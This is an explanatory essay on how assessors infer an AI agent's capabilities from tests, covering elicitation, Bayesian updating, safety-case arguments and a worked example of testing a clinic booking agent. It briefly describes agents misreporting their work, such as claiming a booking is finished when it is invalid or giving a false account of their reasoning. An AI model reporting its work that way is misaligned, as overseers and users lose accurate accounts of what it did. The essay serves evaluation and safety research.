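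*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which a tester can bring out by prompting or steering a model, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ability to answer the car-wash question was latent, since the right prompt brought it out. A company that uses a bad prompt may see only failures, but a safety assessor still has to count the ability because someone else may find a prompt that works.

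It's also hard to tell a task an agent can't do from one it can do occasionally. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds to separate tasks a model has practically no chance of solving from tasks it solves reliably, with lucky guesses in between. Twenty failures in twenty independent attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to 14%. At that rate, an agent with four tries and reliable feedback would succeed 45% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1%, an assessor would need about 300 failures in a row. Even at 1%, the agent would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

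### Whether the task needs the skill from the model

An assessor can find out whether a task needs a skill by supplying the result of that skill and seeing what changes. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a method for models that process images as well as text. It measures the chance that a model succeeds at a task $X$ when the tester sets the state $A$ of the task's prerequisites:

$$\text{Cap}(X; a) = P(X = 1 \mid do(A = a))$$

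Here $X = 1$ means success, and $do$ means that the tester intervenes instead of waiting for the state to occur. The tester measures success when the model is given no answers to the prerequisite questions, correct answers, and wrong answers. If the skill matters, correct answers should make a model that lacks it more likely to succeed, and wrong answers should make success less likely.

For the clinic's agent, the prerequisite is knowing which slot is valid. The assessor could run the booking on the ordinary site and on a copy that accepts any slot. These invented figures show the percentage of runs that end with a valid booking:

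| Site | Nothing supplied | Agent told "Thursday" | Agent told "Wednesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects invalid slots and gives the reason | 95 | 98 | 94 |
| Accepts any slot | 45 | 98 | 5 |

On the ordinary site, the agent does well even with the wrong answer. Without rejections, it usually fails unless it knows the right slot. The task therefore requires checking the rules, but the ordinary site can do this for the agent by rejecting wrong slots. An assessor who saw only the ordinary site's row might conclude that no checking was needed. That would be true if the clinic's receptionist settled every appointment time by telephone, and then the supplied answer would make no difference on either site.

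The claim that nothing in the environment can replace the skill is the hardest to establish, because it covers every environment where someone might use the agent. In the survey experiment, text descriptions let models that couldn't process pictures answer questions about them. A human user can also replace a skill. A model that can't write working malware alone might still enable an inexperienced programmer to write it, if that person can do the steps the model gets wrong.

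### Children who sell in markets

People also fail tests of skills they seem to use every day. *Mathematics in the streets and in schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) studied five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked what various purchases would cost, then gave the children a formal test based on the same problems. The children answered 98.2% correctly when they were selling, 73.7% in word problems and 36.8% in sums without context.

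Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, found the same gap in much larger groups in India. In Kolkata, undercover buyers visited 201 children who worked in markets. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees, then pay the 37 rupees with a 200-rupee note. In each of three sales, 95% to 98% of the children gave the right total and change by their second try. But only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number in a written test. So at least 93% of the children who failed the division got the first sale right, even if every child who got that sale wrong also failed the division.

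Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. In Kolkata, the children did even worse when interviewers asked new division problems aloud, so writing wasn't the obstacle. In Delhi, where only 15% of working children could do the written division, paying them for right answers to market problems didn't clearly change their results. Encouragement reduced their stress but didn't improve their subtraction. The children's failure, like Nim's, persisted in fairer conditions, so they probably did lack the skill of division as schools teach it.

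Which premise fails depends on what the assessor thinks the written test measures. If it is supposed to measure arithmetic in general, it was a poor test, because the children could do arithmetic. It was a good test of the methods that schools teach, but selling vegetables doesn't require those methods, and many of the children had their own, such as turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43.

Inferring too much from a pass would also have been a mistake. Of the Delhi school children who didn't sell in markets, 56% could do the written division. In a later group, only 10% gave the right change in a pretend market with a time limit and no pen or paper.

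The comparison with the clinic's agent is limited because the children did the calculations themselves. According to Scroll.in, about 90% of the Kolkata children were right on their first attempt, so the chance to correct a mistake explains little of their success. They could also often handle unfamiliar goods and prices, though less accurately. The clinic's agent may depend entirely on the site to check its choice. If so, it would do much worse on a site that accepted everything. The children's results therefore show that a test can miss a skill, but they don't show that an environment can make up for a missing one.

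### How much a failure should change the estimate

An assessor who can't establish all four premises can still learn something from a failed test. How much depends on how often agents that can do the task fail the test anyway. Let $C$ mean that the agent can do the task and $F$ that it failed the test. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(C \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(F \mid C)\,P(C) + P(F \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

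Suppose the assessor starts out 50% confident that the agent can do the task, and that 90% of incapable agents fail the test. If 40% of capable agents also fail it, a failure lowers the probability to 0.20/0.65, or 31%. If only 5% of capable agents fail it, the probability falls to 5%. The starting estimate matters as well:

| Probability before the test | After a failure, if 40% of capable agents fail | After a failure, if 5% of capable agents fail |
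|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 90% | 80% | 33% |

If an agent has already done several similar tasks, the assessor might start with a 90% probability that it can do this one. Even if the agent then failed the better test, there would be a one in three chance that it can do the task.

In the belief experiment's narrow test, a failed question should have lowered an assessor's estimate that the model could do the matching task from about 80% to 73% for GPT-5, and from about 48% to 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each rate describes one model's results across many items, so it may not carry over to other models or tasks.

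Further failures lower the probability that an agent is capable only if they provide new information. If 40% of capable agents and 90% of incapable ones fail each question, and failures are independent, one failure lowers the probability from 50% to 31%, and three lower it to 8%. But if the capable agents that fail do so because the prompt confuses them, they may fail all three questions. If incapable agents also fail either all three or none, the probability stays at 31% after three failures. An assessor would then learn more by changing the prompt than by asking more questions with the old one.

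Passing a test can also be much stronger evidence of ability than failing it is of inability. If 40% of capable agents and 90% of incapable ones fail, a pass raises the probability that an agent is capable from 50% to 86%, while a failure lowers it only to 31%. Ruling out an ability requires a test that capable agents almost never fail.

### Inability arguments and elicitation

Safety assessors sometimes need to rule out an ability. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use in a given way. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes four kinds of argument that a safety case can contain. An inability argument claims that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument claims that it couldn't do so given the control measures around it. A trustworthiness argument claims that it would behave well even though it could cause great harm.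 A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers that judge the system to be safe. As their systems became more powerful, developers would rely less on inability arguments and more on the other three.

An inability argument is hard to support with narrow tests because it must cover "any realistic setting." The assessor has to consider better prompts, tools, helpful error messages, repeated attempts and users who can do some of the work. A narrow test leaves most of these out, so a capable agent could easily fail it.

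Elicitation is meant to make such failures rare. In its guidelines, METR (2024) tells evaluators who have several versions of a model or its harness to use the best-performing one, then sort the remaining failures into "spurious" ones, which are easy to fix, and "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. If a clinic run fails because the harness cuts off the list of slots, the failure is spurious. It is more likely to be real if the agent sees every slot and rule but still picks Wednesday under every prompt the evaluators try.

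The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* makes similar recommendations. Developers should often give the model a browser and a way to run code, allow many attempts where a real attacker would have them, and read run records to find and fix spurious failures. As an extra step, the post suggests training the model on similar tasks, which could bring out abilities that prompting misses.

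METR acknowledges that evaluators using its approach may underestimate a model if they mistake a fixable failure for a real one, or if a limitation that further work would fix never appears as a specific failure. They may also overestimate it if they excuse a real failure as spurious. The work is labour-intensive, though METR hopes a small, experienced team could do it within a month.

When evaluators want to rule out an ability, giving the agent too much help does less harm than giving it too little. Suppose elicitation cuts the share of capable agents that fail from 40% to 5%, but the evaluators help so much that only half of the incapable agents fail. If the initial estimate that an agent is capable is 50%, a failure still lowers it to 9%. A pass raises it only to 66%, which justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that the agent is dangerous.

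Evaluators may also run out of time. While METR had access to OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Small changes to the harness had improved the results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A developer that relies on such evaluations to decide when to take extra precautions then has to decide without a clear answer. If the precautions are meant to start once a model may have crossed a threshold, treating unexplained failures as inability would defeat the purpose of the evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that inability is difficult to prove with high confidence.

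### Why assessors still use narrow tests

Narrow tests are cheap enough to run in large numbers. If a model answers about half of 1,000 independent questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, compared with about 12 for 65 web tasks. An assessor can also repeat the same questions on next year's model, whereas a live website may have changed by then.

Narrow tests are also better for diagnosing failures, because the tester controls everything the model sees. When an agent fails on the clinic's site, the cause could be the model, the harness or the page. A set of questions that differ only in the length of one slot can show whether the model overlooks durations. Because narrow tests give no feedback, they are a poor guide to what an agent can do on a helpful site, but a better one to what the model can do unaided. Unaided ability matters for tasks where errors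 give no warning or can't be undone. Questions may also be the only safe way to test some dangerous abilities, since nobody should let an agent carry out a real attack to see whether it can.

Scores on narrow tests can also predict performance elsewhere, as PACE showed by estimating average agent scores from 100 questions. Earlier, *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) studied models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. It used tests of eight specific capabilities to predict each model's accuracy on types of text it hadn't been trained on. The tests were a strong signal of that accuracy, particularly for types of text further from the training data. In some cases, though, models that did better on one capability did worse on new types of text. These models gave a single answer and had no environment to help them, so the result supports using narrow tests for that kind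 of task more than for agents.

### Testing the clinic's agent

Before testing the clinic's agent, the assessor should find out which errors the site catches and which the agent can undo. They can enter a weekend slot, an early slot and a short slot by hand and note what the site returns. They should also try a slot that breaks a requirement the site has no record of, such as a patient's need to leave by 16:30, and include cases like this in the test. If the clinic charges for cancellations, even an error the agent notices may cost money to fix.

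Next, the assessor varies how many slots the agent may choose before the run ends. This table compares three invented agents by the percentage of runs in which they have found the valid slot:

| Agent | 1 choice | 2 choices | 3 choices | 4 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses without repeating a slot | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Always tries Wednesday, then uses the error message | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
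| Works out the answer 90% of the time, otherwise guesses | 90 | 93 | 97 | 100 |

All three agents finish every booking with four choices, so they would score the same on a test with a generous step budget. With one choice, the agent that uses the error message looks worse than guessing. The assessor needs the whole row to see that this agent reliably corrects itself after one error.

The assessor then removes the feedback in stages. One copy of the site rejects a wrong slot without explanation, so the agent gets another try but doesn't learn which rule it broke. If the agent that starts with Wednesday now needs more tries, the explanation was helping it. Another copy accepts any slot, and the assessor scores the final reservation. If the agent still does much better than the model did on the standalone question, something other than the rejections must be helping. The question may have been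 unclear, or the agent may be using greyed-out slots or the site's filters. The assessor can remove these one at a time too.

To help decide between these explanations, the assessor should check the run records to see whether the agent opened the page before choosing on first visits, whether it used a filter, and what it did right after a rejection. If the agent says it compared the lengths but never opened a page that shows them, its explanation is wrong. The assessor should also read some successful runs, since a shortcut or a lucky guess won't appear among the failures.

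Finally, the assessor repeats the test with different slots and rules, so that an agent can't succeed by always choosing Thursday. Twenty successes in twenty independent bookings would show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above about 86%. Running each booking several times shows whether the agent succeeds consistently or fails the same few bookings every time. The assessor should report the average success rate, the share of bookings that succeeded in every run, and how often the agent said it had finished when the booking was invalid.

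An assessment should report the success rate along with the conditions it was measured under. In the invented figures from earlier, the agent makes a valid booking in 95% of runs when the site explains its rejections and in 45% when the site accepts any slot. A patient who has to leave by 16:30 should expect a success rate closer to the lower figure, because the clinic's site won't reject a slot that ends too late for them.
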